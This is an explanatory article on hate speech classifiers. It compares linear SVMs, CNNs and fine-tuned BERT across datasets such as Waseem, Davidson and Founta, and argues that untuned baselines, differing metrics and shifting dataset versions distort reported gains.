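# Weak baselines in hate speech detection: comparing linear models, convolutional networks and fine-tuned BERT

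## Hate speech classifiers, their datasets and their scores

Hate speech detection is the automatic recognition of text that attacks people because of their race, religion, sex, sexual orientation or some other part of their identity. Social media companies have rules against such text but receive far too many posts for human moderators to read. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) traces the task to the early 2010s and reports that most if not all proposed methods use supervised learning. In supervised learning, people label thousands of posts, for example as "hateful" or "not hateful". A program then adjusts a set of internal numbers until its outputs agree with most of those labels. The resulting function, called a classifier, takes a new post and returns a label.

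Researchers who propose a new classifier normally compare it with a simpler or older one, the baseline, and present the difference in scores as evidence of progress. That difference depends on the new idea, but also on who labelled the posts, how each model works and which metric the researchers chose.

### What the labels mean

There is no agreed definition of hate speech. MacAvaney, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Hate speech detection*, compare six definitions, which differ even on whether the victim can be one person. The *Encyclopedia of the American Constitution* includes attacks on an individual. de Gibert, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum*, require a deliberate attack on a specific group, motivated by the group's identity. They therefore did not count a sentence about hating the comedian Chris Rock, because it was about one man, although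 they thought it safe to assume that his skin colour was the reason for the hatred.

By contrast, Basile, Bosco and colleagues (2019), in *SemEval-2019 Task 5*, accept individual targets in HatEval, their competition on hate against women and immigrants. In their English test data, about 81% of the hateful tweets about women target an individual. Most of those tweets would presumably fail the group condition that de Gibert and colleagues set.

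Datasets also differ in how they treat offensive words. *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (Waseem and Hovy, 2016) lists eleven criteria, any one of which is enough to flag a tweet, and the first is the use of a sexist or racial slur. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) told annotators that no single word, however offensive, was enough to make a post hate speech. It also gave them a middle label for posts that are offensive but not hateful, which they tended to use for sexist insults. So the same tweet can be labelled "sexist" in one dataset and only "offensive" in the other.

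One tweet in the Davidson data begins "As a woman you shouldn't complain about cleaning up your house" and goes on to say that men should take the trash out. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for HateOffensive*, all three annotators chose "neither", meaning neither hate speech nor offensive language. But Waseem and Hovy's list of criteria for hate speech includes negative stereotypes, and someone working from it could just as reasonably mark the tweet as sexist. A classifier can only reproduce the rule behind its labels, so a model that scores well under one rule may score badly under another.

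Annotators disagree about how to label some posts even when they follow the same rule. Kappa measures their agreement after subtracting what chance alone would produce, with 1 as perfect agreement. Waseem and Hovy report a kappa of 0.84, while de Gibert and colleagues report a little over 0.6, even after they had labelled a trial batch, discussed the results and revised their guidelines. Some of a model's apparent errors on a test set are on posts that careful readers label differently.

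### Six datasets

Hateful posts are rare. *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (Founta, Djouvas and colleagues, 2018) estimates that between 0.1% and 3% of all tweets are abusive, depending on the label. A random sample would contain very few hateful posts to learn from, so dataset builders usually search for them, and where they search affects what the dataset contains.

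Waseem and Hovy built what later papers call the Waseem dataset by searching Twitter for slurs and for terms that tend to attract abuse, including the hashtag of *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking show whose female contestants drew sexist comments. They labelled 16,914 of the 136,052 tweets they found, and had an outside annotator review the labels. They announced a release of only the tweet identifiers and labels, so anyone who wants the text has to download it from Twitter. The racist tweets came from nine accounts, so it matters a good deal how one divides the data.

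Davidson and colleagues started from Hatebase, an online lexicon of terms that internet users had identified as hate speech. They found 33,458 Twitter users who had used these terms, collected 85.4 million of their tweets, and drew about 25,000 that contained a term from the lexicon. At least three paid crowd workers labelled each tweet, and the majority decided the label. Only about one tweet in twenty was labelled hate speech, so the lexicon is a poor detector by itself. The paper reports 24,802 labelled tweets, but the public file has 24,783. In *Deep Learning for Hate Speech Detection*, Malik, Pang and colleagues (2023) count 1,430 hateful tweets, 19,190 offensive and 4,163 neither.

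The Founta dataset is closer to a random sample. Seven eighths of the original 80,000 tweets came from an ordinary stream of Twitter traffic, and the researchers chose the rest for strongly negative wording and at least one offensive term. They began with seven labels. In trial rounds, crowd workers often confused "offensive", "abusive" and "aggressive", so the researchers merged the three and dropped "cyberbullying", which almost nobody used, leaving abusive, hateful, normal and spam. An updated version, *Public Dataset for "Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior"* (Founta, Djouvas and colleagues, 2020), has about 100,000 tweets, of which about 8,000 repeat the text of another tweet because of retweets.

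HatEval has 13,000 English and 6,600 Spanish tweets. The English tweets are split into 10,000 for training and development and 3,000 for testing. About 10% of all the tweets the organisers annotated were hateful, but they raised the share to about 42% in the dataset. This makes the classes easier to learn but the data less like Twitter.

The two remaining datasets come mostly from outside Twitter. De Gibert and colleagues took 10,568 sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and kept 9,916 after removing very short and very long ones. Sentences that are hateful only together with their neighbours are labelled "relation". The annotators could also open the rest of the thread, which a classifier given one sentence at a time does not receive. They did so for 23% of the hateful sentences and 8% of the others.

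TRAC, a 2018 competition, covered aggression rather than hate. *Benchmarking Aggression Identification in Social Media* (Kumar, Ojha and colleagues, 2018) provided Facebook comments in English and Hindi, labelled as overtly aggressive, covertly aggressive or non-aggressive. Participants complained about some of the labels, and the organisers conceded that a number of them looked highly implausible. Hate speech researchers still use the data, reasoning that aggression and hate often occur together.

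| Dataset | Source | Size | Class shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem | Twitter | 16,914 | neither 68.3%, sexist 20.0%, racist 11.7% |
| Davidson | Twitter | 24,783 | offensive 77.4%, neither 16.8%, hate 5.8% |
| Founta (updated) | Twitter | about 100,000 | normal 53.9%, abusive 27.2%, spam 14.0%, hateful 5.0% |
| HatEval (English) | Twitter | 13,000 | not hateful 58%, hateful 42% |
| Stormfront | web forum | 9,916 sentences | not hate 86.1%, hate 11.3%, relation 1.7%, skipped 0.9% |
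| TRAC (English) | Facebook, with an extra Twitter test | 15,916 comments and 1,257 tweets | Facebook: non-aggressive 69%, overt 16%, covert 16% |

The TRAC shares are those that MacAvaney and colleagues list, and they do not state which part of the Facebook data they counted.

### One post through three models

Take the first half of the tweet about cleaning, eleven words long, and suppose that the only question is whether it is hateful.

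**TF-IDF and a linear SVM.** This model starts by counting. Each distinct word in the training posts becomes a feature, and a post becomes a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. TF-IDF sets each number to the count of the word in the post, multiplied by ln(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of posts in the collection and *n* the number that contain the word. Common words get small values and rare ones large values. (Software packages vary the formula a little and usually rescale each post to the same length.)

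The linear support vector machine, or SVM, holds one learned weight per feature. It multiplies each TF-IDF value by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. A total above zero means "hateful". With invented figures for a collection of 10,000 posts, and weights of zero for the words left out, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Word | Posts containing it | TF-IDF value | Learned weight | Product |
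|---|---|---|---|---|
| you | 4,000 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| woman | 200 | 3.91 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| complain | 50 | 5.30 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| cleaning | 20 | 6.21 | −0.04 | −0.25 |

The products sum to 0.62. If the constant is −0.90, the total is −0.28, and the output is "not hateful".

Training picks the weights *w* and the constant *b* that minimise

½‖*w*‖² + *C* Σ max(0, 1 − *y*(*w*·*x* + *b*)),

where *x* is the list of numbers for a training post, *y* is +1 if the post is hateful and −1 if not, and the sum runs over all training posts. The second term is a charge for every post that lies on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The first term keeps the weights small, which amounts to keeping a wide margin between the classes. *C* sets the exchange rate between them: a large *C* fits the training posts closely, a small one tolerates more mistakes in return for a simpler boundary.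 For three or more labels, researchers commonly train one such scorer per label and take the highest total.

This scheme discards word order, but n-grams recover some of it by treating a phrase such as "shouldn't complain" as a single feature. Short runs of characters such as "wom" or "oman" can also be features, and they still match when somebody misspells or disguises a word.

A **convolutional neural network (CNN)** starts from word vectors, which are lists of perhaps 100 numbers derived from a large body of text. Words with similar uses have similar vectors. Stacking the vectors for the post's eleven words makes a grid of 11 rows and 100 columns, which *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) compares to an image.

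A filter is a smaller grid of learned weights, say 3 rows by 100 columns. The network lays it over words 1 to 3, multiplies the overlapping numbers, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a non-linear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. It then moves the filter down one word and repeats, which gives 11 − 3 + 1 = 9 positions in an eleven-word post. Suppose training has produced a filter with a high output wherever a word for a group of people comes just before a prohibition. The output might be 2.1 at "woman you shouldn't" and near zero at the other eight positions. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (2014) keeps only the maximum, here 2.1, and discards its position. Each filter therefore contributes one number, however long the post is. With 300 filters of various heights, the post becomes 300 numbers, and a final layer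 turns these into a probability for each label.

The CNN's main advantage over the SVM is that it gives nearly the same output for "girl you shouldn't" as for "woman you shouldn't", because the vectors for "girl" and "woman" are close. An SVM on words needs a separate weight for each word and has none for a word that never occurred in training. The CNN's limitation is that a filter of this size covers only three neighbouring words.

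**Fine-tuned BERT.** The CNN just described gives a word the same input vector wherever it appears, so "trash" has the same vector whether it means household rubbish, as in the second half of the tweet, or is used as an insult for people. BERT splits the post into words and pieces of words, gives each piece a starting vector, and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers, twelve in the version that Malik and colleagues used. In every layer, each piece's vector takes in a weighted mixture of the vectors of all the other pieces, to its left and to its right. By the last layer, the vector for "trash" in "take the trash out" differs from the one in a sentence about immigrants.

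In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained a network on a large quantity of unlabelled text, largely by hiding words and having the network predict them from the context on both sides. To make a classifier, one adds a single output layer. Usually, a special marker is placed at the front of the post, and the output layer converts the marker's final vector of 768 numbers into a probability for each label. Fine-tuning then trains both the old layers and the new one on labelled posts. The pretrained weights therefore reflect a great deal of English before fine-tuning begins, whereas the SVM starts with no prior training. BERT usually scores higher in published comparisons, with exceptions.

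### Training, validation and test sets

Researchers divide a dataset into three parts. They use the training set to fit the model's weights and the validation set, or development set, to choose between versions of the model. They should not use the test set for either purpose, because it stands in for posts that nobody has collected yet. As Yin and Zubiaga point out, this works only if future posts come from the same distribution as the test set.

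Choosing between versions mostly means choosing hyperparameters, the settings that a person fixes before training starts. For the SVM, these include *C* and the lengths of the n-grams. For the CNN, they include the number and height of the filters. For BERT, they include the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and the number of passes over the data. Tuning means trying out different settings, and the tuning budget is the number of settings tried or the computing time used.

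HatEval and TRAC come with fixed test sets, but the Davidson data is published without a split, so each research team makes its own and two published scores may refer to different test tweets. Some teams instead use cross-validation, dividing the data into, for example, ten parts and testing on each part in turn after training on the other nine.

Neural networks add another source of variation. The starting weights of a CNN, or of the new layer on top of BERT, are random, and so is the order of the training posts. A number called the seed determines these random choices, and changing it alone changes the score. A linear SVM has a single best solution for given data and settings, so its score hardly depends on the seed.

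### Precision, recall and the two kinds of average

Take an invented test set of 1,000 posts, 100 of them hateful, and a classifier with these results:

| | Output: hateful | Output: not hateful |
|---|---|---|
| **Label: hateful** | 60 | 40 |
| **Label: not hateful** | 60 | 840 |

Accuracy, the share of correct outputs, is 900 out of 1,000, or 0.90. Precision for the hateful class is the share of flagged posts that really are hateful: 60 of 120, or 0.50. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flagged: 60 of 100, or 0.60. F1 combines them as

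F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which gives 0.55. It is low whenever either ingredient is low, so nobody can get a good F1 by flagging everything. The same calculation for the class "not hateful" gives a precision of 0.95, a recall of 0.93 and an F1 of 0.94.

Papers usually report a single number, and there are two common ways to calculate it. Macro F1 is the plain average of the class scores, (0.55 + 0.94)/2 = 0.74. Weighted F1 counts each class in proportion to its size, 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.94 = 0.90. The two scores for the same classifier are 16 points apart (a point, here and in most papers, is one hundredth). A useless program that outputs "not hateful" for every post would still have a weighted F1 of 0.85, while its macro F1 would be 0.47.

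Davidson and colleagues' best model has an overall F1 of 0.90, but its precision on the hate class is 0.44 and its recall 0.61, for an F1 of about 0.51. The 0.90 cannot be a macro average, because macro F1 would be at most 0.84 even with perfect scores on the other two classes. The large "offensive" class raises the overall score. Competitions have also used different averages. TRAC ranked its entries by weighted F1, and HatEval, a year later, by macro F1.

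### Weak baselines

A weak baseline scores lower than the same method would if it were properly set up and tuned. Suppose a paper reports a macro F1 of 0.78 for a new network and 0.70 for a TF-IDF SVM with default settings, a gain of 8 points. A second team tries twenty values of *C*, adds character n-grams, picks the best combination on the validation set, and gets 0.74 from the SVM on the same test posts. The gain is now 4 points, so half of the original gain came from the poor setup of the baseline. This error tends to favor the new model, because researchers have more reason to improve their own model than the baseline.

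Default settings are common in this field. Malik and colleagues ran their SVM with the recommended settings of scikit-learn, a Python library. The official HatEval baseline was a linear SVM on TF-IDF features, also with scikit-learn's defaults, and 49% of the 69 English submissions beat it, though it is unknown how many would have beaten a tuned SVM.

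## What the head-to-head comparisons have found

A claim that one kind of model beats another is most convincing when one team trains both on the same posts and scores them on the same test set. Few papers do this for linear models, CNNs and BERT together. Many train only two of the three, and some copy the baseline's score from an earlier paper.

Several teams use logistic regression instead of an SVM as their linear model. It scores a post in the same way, then converts the score into a probability. With the same features and similar regularisation, the two usually perform about equally well.

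### CNNs against linear models

In early comparisons, neural networks had little or no advantage over simpler models. The survey *Tackling Online Abuse* (2019) describes a 2016 experiment by Mehdad and Tetreault on Yahoo comments, in which an SVM on character n-grams beat their recurrent networks, which process a text one word or character at a time and keep a running summary of it. In *One-step and Two-step Classification for Abusive Language Detection on Twitter* (2017), Park and Fung trained CNNs on about 20,000 tweets labelled for sexism and racism. Their best CNN had an F1 of 0.827, compared with 0.824 for logistic regression used in two steps, first to find abusive tweets and then to sort them into sexist and racist ones.

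The broadest early test is the replication in *All You Need is "Love"* by Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018). They rebuilt published models and trained four of them on each of four datasets, always with two labels:

- about 116,000 Wikipedia comments, labelled for personal attacks
- the Davidson tweets, with "offensive" and "neither" merged into one class
- the Waseem tweets, with "racist" and "sexist" merged
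- 2,435 tweets about refugees and Muslims, 414 of them hateful

Logistic regression on runs of one to five characters had macro F1 scores of 0.86, 0.63, 0.82 and 0.85 on the four datasets, in that order. A CNN with a recurrent layer on top scored 0.87, 0.70, 0.83 and 0.81. A purely recurrent network did worse than logistic regression on three of the four.

The choice of datasets did not favour the linear model, whose designers had built it for the Wikipedia comments, whereas the CNN's designers had developed theirs on the three Twitter datasets. Logistic regression still scored 4 points higher on the tweets about refugees and Muslims, although so few of these were hateful that a handful could account for the gap. The CNN won clearly only on the Davidson data, by 7 points. Gröndahl and colleagues concluded that the networks had probably learned features much like simple n-grams, and that the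 data and the labelling rules matter more than the architecture. They also tried to reproduce a large published gain from adding decision trees to the recurrent network, but when they ran the original code, the network alone scored better.

*Comparative Studies of Detecting Abusive Language on Twitter* by Lee, Yoon and Jung (2018) shows most clearly how much the choice of linear model matters. They used the 70,904 of the Founta dataset's 99,996 tweets that they could still download, and averaged five rounds of ten-fold cross-validation. The best logistic regression and the best CNN tied at a weighted F1 of 0.783, while a recurrent network reached 0.805. But their linear SVM got only 0.740 with the same character features as the best logistic regression.

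That gap is odd, because Lee and colleagues describe the SVM as having a logistic loss and the same type of penalty on large weights, which effectively makes it logistic regression. The 4-point difference probably comes from the strength of the penalty or some detail of the software. The SVM caught 7% of the hateful tweets, while logistic regression and the CNN each caught 18%. If they had trained only the SVM, they would have reported a 4-point gain for the CNN, and readers could not have seen from the table that the baseline was weak.

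Some results do favour CNNs. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Toxic Comment Classification* (2018) compared a CNN with an SVM and three other simple classifiers on comments from a Kaggle competition. The CNN's precision for toxic comments was above 90%, while the other methods scored between 65% and 85%. But the simple classifiers used only bag-of-words features, and precision doesn't measure how many toxic comments a model misses. Gröndahl and colleagues compared a CNN with a linear model that used character n-grams, and the two models' scores on Wikipedia comments differed by one point.

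*Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias* (Huang, Xing and colleagues, 2020) compared a CNN with a logistic regression in five languages. The logistic regression used runs of one to three words, with nearly all settings at their defaults. In English, with 83,077 tweets, the two had almost the same macro F1 (0.845 for the CNN and 0.841 for logistic regression). The CNN led by 2 points in Italian, 3.5 in Polish and 10 in Portuguese, and trailed by 5 in Spanish. The Portuguese lead was measured on a test set of only about 280 tweets, 15% of the 1,852 in that dataset.

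### A stack of SVMs against BERT

A pretrained language model also scored below the baselines in an early test. Gröndahl and colleagues fine-tuned ULMFiT, a related model slightly older than BERT, on their three Twitter datasets. It scored 0.62, 0.75 and 0.80, while the baselines scored 0.66, 0.84 and 0.86. The team called the result preliminary, and BERT came out later that year.

The linear models that performed best against BERT come from MacAvaney and colleagues, who combined eleven SVMs. Five of them each use word sequences of a single length, from one word to five, and another five do the same with characters. Each of these ten produces a probability for every label. The eleventh SVM takes these probabilities as its features, 20 of them if there are two labels, and makes the final decision.

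The features are separated because SVMs penalize large weights. In a single SVM, a large weight on a rare phrase incurs the same penalty as one on a common word but helps with only a few training posts, so the phrase's weight stays small even if the phrase is nearly always hateful. An SVM that receives only two-word phrases has far fewer weights to fit, and MacAvaney and colleagues argue that a rare but predictive phrase is then less likely to be outweighed by other features.

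Here is an invented example with three of the ten SVMs:

| First-level SVM | Probability of "hateful" | Weight in the final SVM | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| single words | 0.35 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| two-word phrases | 0.80 | 1.5 | 1.20 |
| runs of four characters | 0.60 | 1.2 | 0.72 |

The products sum to 2.27. Adding the constant of −1.90 gives 0.37, so the output is "hateful", although the single words suggested "not hateful". In the actual experiments, the combined model was at least two percentage points more accurate than any of its parts.

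On TRAC, the stacked SVM beat BERT, with a macro F1 of 0.537 against 0.523. Its weighted F1 was at least 1.3 points higher than that of every team in the original competition, some of which had used additional data. On Stormfront, it lost to BERT, with 0.803 against 0.820. That gap amounts to only seven or eight sentences, because the comparison used the split from de Gibert and colleagues, who had drawn a balanced subset of about 2,000 sentences and set aside 20% for testing.

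The best published accuracy on Stormfront had earlier been 0.73, from a recurrent network, while the stacked SVM got 0.80. For about a year, researchers could have claimed to beat the state of the art with a new network that scored between 0.73 and 0.80, below what linear models can achieve on this dataset.

The tuning did not disadvantage BERT. MacAvaney and colleagues tried all the hyperparameters that BERT's developers suggest, but used a *C* of 0.1 for every SVM in the stack. They did use the validation set to choose between raw counts and TF-IDF for the character features on TRAC.

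On the Davidson and HatEval data the stacked SVM was not among the top two, which are the only models in the paper's main results. An ensemble of ten CNNs led BERT in macro F1 on both, by 2 points on Davidson (0.912 against 0.892) and by 0.3 on HatEval (0.748 against 0.745). The ten networks differed in their starting weights, and the ensemble averaged their outputs. Such averaging removes some of the bad luck of a single training run. Ten BERTs might have gained from it too. (The Davidson scores are also more than 10 points above what other teams get with three labels, which suggests a different version of the data.)

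### BERT's lead over different baselines

Malik and colleagues trained 14 models on three datasets and found that BERT performed best. On the Davidson data, the SVM had a macro F1 of 0.66, the GloVe CNN 0.69 and BERT 0.76. On the Founta data, the scores were 0.64, 0.52 and 0.67. The CNN baseline uses GloVe word vectors pretrained on two billion tweets. The strongest BERT model on the Davidson data has a small CNN in place of the usual output layer.

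BERT's lead over the SVM is 10 points on one dataset and 3 on the other. But the team left the SVM at its default settings and, to save computing time, limited the TF-IDF vocabulary to 10,000 words. They also trained two other models on the same TF-IDF features. One used boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors of the earlier ones. It scored 0.70 on the Davidson data, which is 6 points below BERT, compared with 10 for the SVM. It also beat the GloVe CNN by a point, even though it had no pretraining.

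The third dataset, 32,000 tweets labelled by whether they are racist or sexist, shows the same pattern. BERT scored 0.90, the SVM 0.77 and a small neural network on TF-IDF features 0.81, so BERT's lead is 13 or 9 points depending on the baseline. Picking the best of three TF-IDF models after seeing the test scores slightly inflates the TF-IDF score. But a paper that reported only the SVM as a baseline would overstate BERT's advantage by about 4 points on two of the three datasets, and even the stronger TF-IDF models had not been tuned.

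The CNN may be the weakest baseline here. Malik and colleagues trained every neural model with a learning rate of 0.00002, which is normal for BERT because its weights need only small adjustments. A CNN has to learn its filters from scratch, and a common starting point for it is 0.001, fifty times as large. With such small steps, the CNN may not have finished learning in the 10 to 25 passes over the data that the team allowed. That would help explain why it scored 12 points below an untuned SVM on the Founta tweets, when Lee and colleagues had found that a CNN matched their best linear model on much the same data.

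Dowlagar and Mamidi (2021), in *HASOCOne@FIRE-HASOC2020*, compared an SVM on TF-IDF features with BERT for their entry in HASOC 2020, a competition on hateful and offensive posts in English, German and Hindi. In English, the SVM had a macro F1 of 0.816 and BERT 0.883. For German and Hindi they used a multilingual BERT, which beat the SVM by 4.6 and 3.8 points respectively. The English gap is about 55 tweets out of 814, so it is much harder to attribute to chance than the Stormfront gap. They do not report the SVM's *C* or indicate that they tried more than one value. A well-tuned SVM might have recovered part of the 6.8 points in English, but the paper does not give enough information to tell how much.

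### 48,049 posts, and the datasets inside them

Abusaqer, Saquer and Shatnawi (2025), in *Efficient Hate Speech Detection*, trained 38 model configurations. Their main dataset has 48,049 posts and combines the Davidson and Waseem tweets with 6,594 comments from a competition on detecting insults. They merged everything hateful, offensive or insulting into one class and used five-fold cross-validation. BERT had an F1 of 0.926, compared with 0.895 for the SVM and 0.875 for a CNN with GloVe vectors.

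This SVM uses an RBF kernel, which makes it nonlinear. It scores a post by its similarity to selected training posts, so the boundary between the classes can curve. The linear model in the study is logistic regression, which scores 0.890. BERT scores about 3.5 points higher than logistic regression, and the best CNN, which has filters of three different heights, scores a little over one point lower.

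BERT's lead varies across the datasets that make up the combined data. On the Davidson tweets, BERT is 1.1 points ahead of logistic regression (0.979 against 0.968). Hateful and offensive tweets are in one class there, which makes the task easy for every model. On the Waseem tweets, the published precision, recall and accuracy are consistent only if the F1 scores are for the non-hateful class, so accuracy is the safer measure. BERT's accuracy is 85.2%, compared with 82.4% for logistic regression and 80.7% for the best CNN.

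On the insult comments, BERT has an F1 of 0.793 and logistic regression 0.567, a gap of more than 22 points, but the gap in accuracy is only 6 points. The accuracy and F1 imply that logistic regression found about 44% of the insults, and that about 81% of the comments it flagged were insulting. BERT found 83% with a precision of 76%. The linear model flagged too few comments, which can be changed without new features or a new model by lowering the threshold or giving the rarer class more weight in training. A good part of the F1 gap therefore looks like a result of the setup, though some of it is probably real, since 6,594 comments are not many for a model without pretraining.

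Abusaqer and colleagues also used three larger collections of 160,500 to 451,709 posts. On all three, the best CNN overtakes logistic regression, by 1.4 to 2.4 points, possibly because a network needs more examples to learn good filters. The SVM with the RBF kernel is still level with the CNN or ahead of it. On a balanced collection of 267,388 unprocessed posts, the F1 scores are 0.837 for logistic regression, 0.860 for the CNN, 0.887 for the RBF SVM and 0.912 for BERT. At this size, a linear model is no longer the best option for TF-IDF features, and a paper that compared BERT only with logistic regression would report a gain of 7.5 points instead of the 2.5 points over the RBF SVM.

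### A failed BERT, and missing linear models

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the same five languages as their CNN and logistic regression, and BERT came last by a wide margin. In English its macro F1 was 0.579, about 26 points below both. They also report the AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen hateful post higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. In English, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.92 and BERT 0.58. In the other four languages, BERT's AUC was between 0.47 and 0.52.

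BERT's poor results in this comparison seem more likely to come from a mistake in the training or evaluation code than from its pretraining on Wikipedia. Huang and colleagues suggest pretraining is the cause because Wikipedia's long, tidy texts have little in common with tweets. But other teams have fine-tuned the same kind of BERT with good results on the Waseem and Founta tweets that make up the study's English data. The learning rate, batch size and four passes over the data are also ordinary. Whatever the cause, beating this BERT by 20 points would be little evidence that a new model is good.

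A different problem arises when researchers take baseline scores from earlier papers instead of training the baseline themselves. *A BERT-Based Transfer Learning Approach for Hate Speech Detection* (Mozafari et al., 2019) does this, and reports weighted F1 scores of 0.88 on Waseem and 0.92 on Davidson for BERT with a CNN on top. A follow-up paper, *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media* (2020), puts the gain on Waseem at 5 points over Park and Fung's best result. Park and Fung's logistic regression was only 0.3 points below their CNN, so the gain over a linear model would be about the same size. But because the old and new scores come from separate experiments, it is unclear how much of the 5 points is due to a different split. Replacing the CNN on top of BERT with a stack of ordinary layers made a larger difference, lowering the score on Waseem from 0.88 to 0.76.

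Some recent papers leave out linear models. Chapagain et al. (2025), in *Advancing Hate Speech Detection with Transformers*, used 1.2 million comments from 36 older datasets but compared only transformers. Mishra, Thakur and Mamidi (2026), in *Enhancing Hate Speech Detection on Social Media*, trained five neural models on the Davidson data with all three labels. BERT had an F1 of 0.78, DistilBERT (a smaller and faster version of BERT) 0.72 and a CNN 0.67.

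They chose the five methods from a ranking of nine, which lists F1 scores of 0.71 for SVMs, 0.81 for CNNs and 0.905 for BERT. They cite different papers for these scores, and the source for BERT is the original BERT paper, which did not test hate speech detection. Based on this ranking, they left the SVM out of their own experiment. The CNN scored 0.67 in that experiment, about the same as the untuned SVM of Malik and colleagues on the same dataset, though on a different split.

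Mishra and colleagues trained every model for three passes over the data. One recurrent network labelled every tweet "offensive", perhaps because three passes were not enough. Its accuracy was still 77.4%, because that was the share of offensive tweets. They also tried BERT with a CNN on top, the combination that did best for Mozafari et al., but it did worse than BERT alone on the hate class.

### The scores side by side

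The table shows the main result of each comparison in which the team trained its own models. A dash means the team did not train such a model or its score is not in the main results. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Comparison | Data | Score | Linear model | CNN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and Fung | sexist and racist tweets | F1 | 0.824 | 0.827 | – |
| Gröndahl and colleagues | Wikipedia comments | macro F1 | 0.86 | 0.87 (with recurrent layer) | – |
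| Gröndahl and colleagues | Davidson, two classes | macro F1 | 0.63 | 0.70 (with recurrent layer) | – |
| Gröndahl and colleagues | Waseem, two classes | macro F1 | 0.82 | 0.83 (with recurrent layer) | – |
| Gröndahl and colleagues | tweets on refugees and Muslims | macro F1 | 0.85 | 0.81 (with recurrent layer) | – |
| Lee and colleagues | Founta | weighted F1 | 0.783 | 0.783 | – |
| MacAvaney and colleagues | Stormfront | macro F1 | 0.803 (stacked) | – | 0.820 |
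| MacAvaney and colleagues | TRAC | macro F1 | 0.537 (stacked) | – | 0.523 |
| MacAvaney and colleagues | Davidson | macro F1 | – | 0.912 (ten CNNs) | 0.892 |
| MacAvaney and colleagues | HatEval | macro F1 | – | 0.748 (ten CNNs) | 0.745 |
| Huang and colleagues | Waseem and Founta tweets | macro F1 | 0.841 | 0.845 | 0.579 |
| Dowlagar and Mamidi | HASOC 2020, English | macro F1 | 0.816 | – | 0.883 |
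| Malik and colleagues | Davidson | macro F1 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Malik and colleagues | Founta | macro F1 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Abusaqer and colleagues | 48,049 combined posts | F1 | 0.890 | 0.877 | 0.926 |
| Mishra and colleagues | Davidson | F1 | – | 0.67 | 0.78 |

Ten rows have both a linear model and a CNN. The CNN is more than one point ahead in only two of them, and more than one point behind in three. Both of its wins are on the Davidson data. This may be because every tweet in that dataset contains a term from the hate speech lexicon, so single words probably separate the classes less well than in other datasets, and word vectors or longer patterns have more to add. In one of the two cases, though, boosted trees on TF-IDF features did just as well as the CNN. These results give little support to the idea that CNNs outperform a good linear model, at least on datasets of ordinary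 size.

BERT has a better record, beating the linear model in five of seven rows, and one of its two losses is the run that almost certainly went wrong. Its lead in those five rows ranges from 1.7 to 10 points, and on the separate datasets of Abusaqer and colleagues it ranges from about 1 point to 22. The lead tends to be largest where the linear model had default settings or flagged too few posts, and smallest where someone had put work into the linear model or the task was easy for every model. Seven rows are too few to separate these causes, but the leads vary too much to support a standard figure for what BERT adds.

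Much of BERT's advantage on the Davidson data comes from hate speech, a small class. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, BERT and the CNN have the same F1 for offensive tweets, 0.94. BERT is ahead by 6 points for "neither" and by 25 for hate speech (0.48 against 0.23). The hate speech gap adds about 8 points to BERT's lead in the three-class average, which is most of the difference between the two models. If a team tests on a tenth of the data, most of that difference comes from about 143 hateful tweets.

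## Fixing the data version, the labels and the score

Malik and colleagues report an F1 of 0.76 for BERT on the Davidson data, MacAvaney and colleagues report 0.89, and Abusaqer and colleagues report 0.98. Better training probably explains little of that spread. Two teams that name the same dataset may have used different tweets, grouped the labels differently or calculated the score with different formulas. If so, the difference between their results is not evidence about the models.

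### Tweets that disappear

Waseem and Hovy released their dataset as 16,907 tweet identifiers. Twitter supplies the text only of tweets that still exist, so the number that can be retrieved falls over time. The early losses were small. *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction* (2018) reports that about 4% of the hateful tweets were missing. *Author Profiling for Hate Speech Detection* (2019) still has 16,202 tweets, with almost the original mix of classes.

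Later in 2019, Bodapati, Gella and colleagues, in *Neural Word Decomposition Models for Abusive Language Detection*, could retrieve only 11,170 tweets, including 17 of the 1,970 racist ones. Evans, Moniz and Coheur (2024), in *A Study on Bias Detection and Classification in Natural Language Processing*, retrieved 10,370 tweets, 12 of them racist. Twitter had suspended the users who wrote 1,920 of the 1,958 missing racist tweets. Suspensions could remove almost the whole class because so few people had written it. *Author Profiling for Hate Speech Detection* traces its racist tweets to 5 of 1,875 users and its sexist tweets to 527.

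*Improved two-stage hate speech classification for twitter based on Deep Neural Networks* (2022) has nearly all the racist tweets again, presumably because the team downloaded them before the suspensions. A paper's publication year is therefore a poor guide to which version of the data it used.

| Version of the Waseem data | Tweets | Racist | Sexist | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released identifiers | 16,907 | 1,970 | 3,378 | 11,559 |
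| *Author Profiling for Hate Speech Detection* | 16,202 | 1,939 | 3,148 | 11,115 |
| Bodapati and colleagues | 11,170 | 17 | 2,914 | 8,239 |
| *Improved two-stage hate speech classification for twitter based on Deep Neural Networks* | 15,998 | 1,943 | 3,166 | 10,889 |
| Abusaqer and colleagues | 16,672 | 1,976 | 3,423 | 11,273 |

The last row has more sexist tweets than the released file, so deletions alone can't explain the difference. Other sizes are also in use, such as the 14,949 tweets in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Hate Speech Detection Using a Data Augmentation Approach* (2021).

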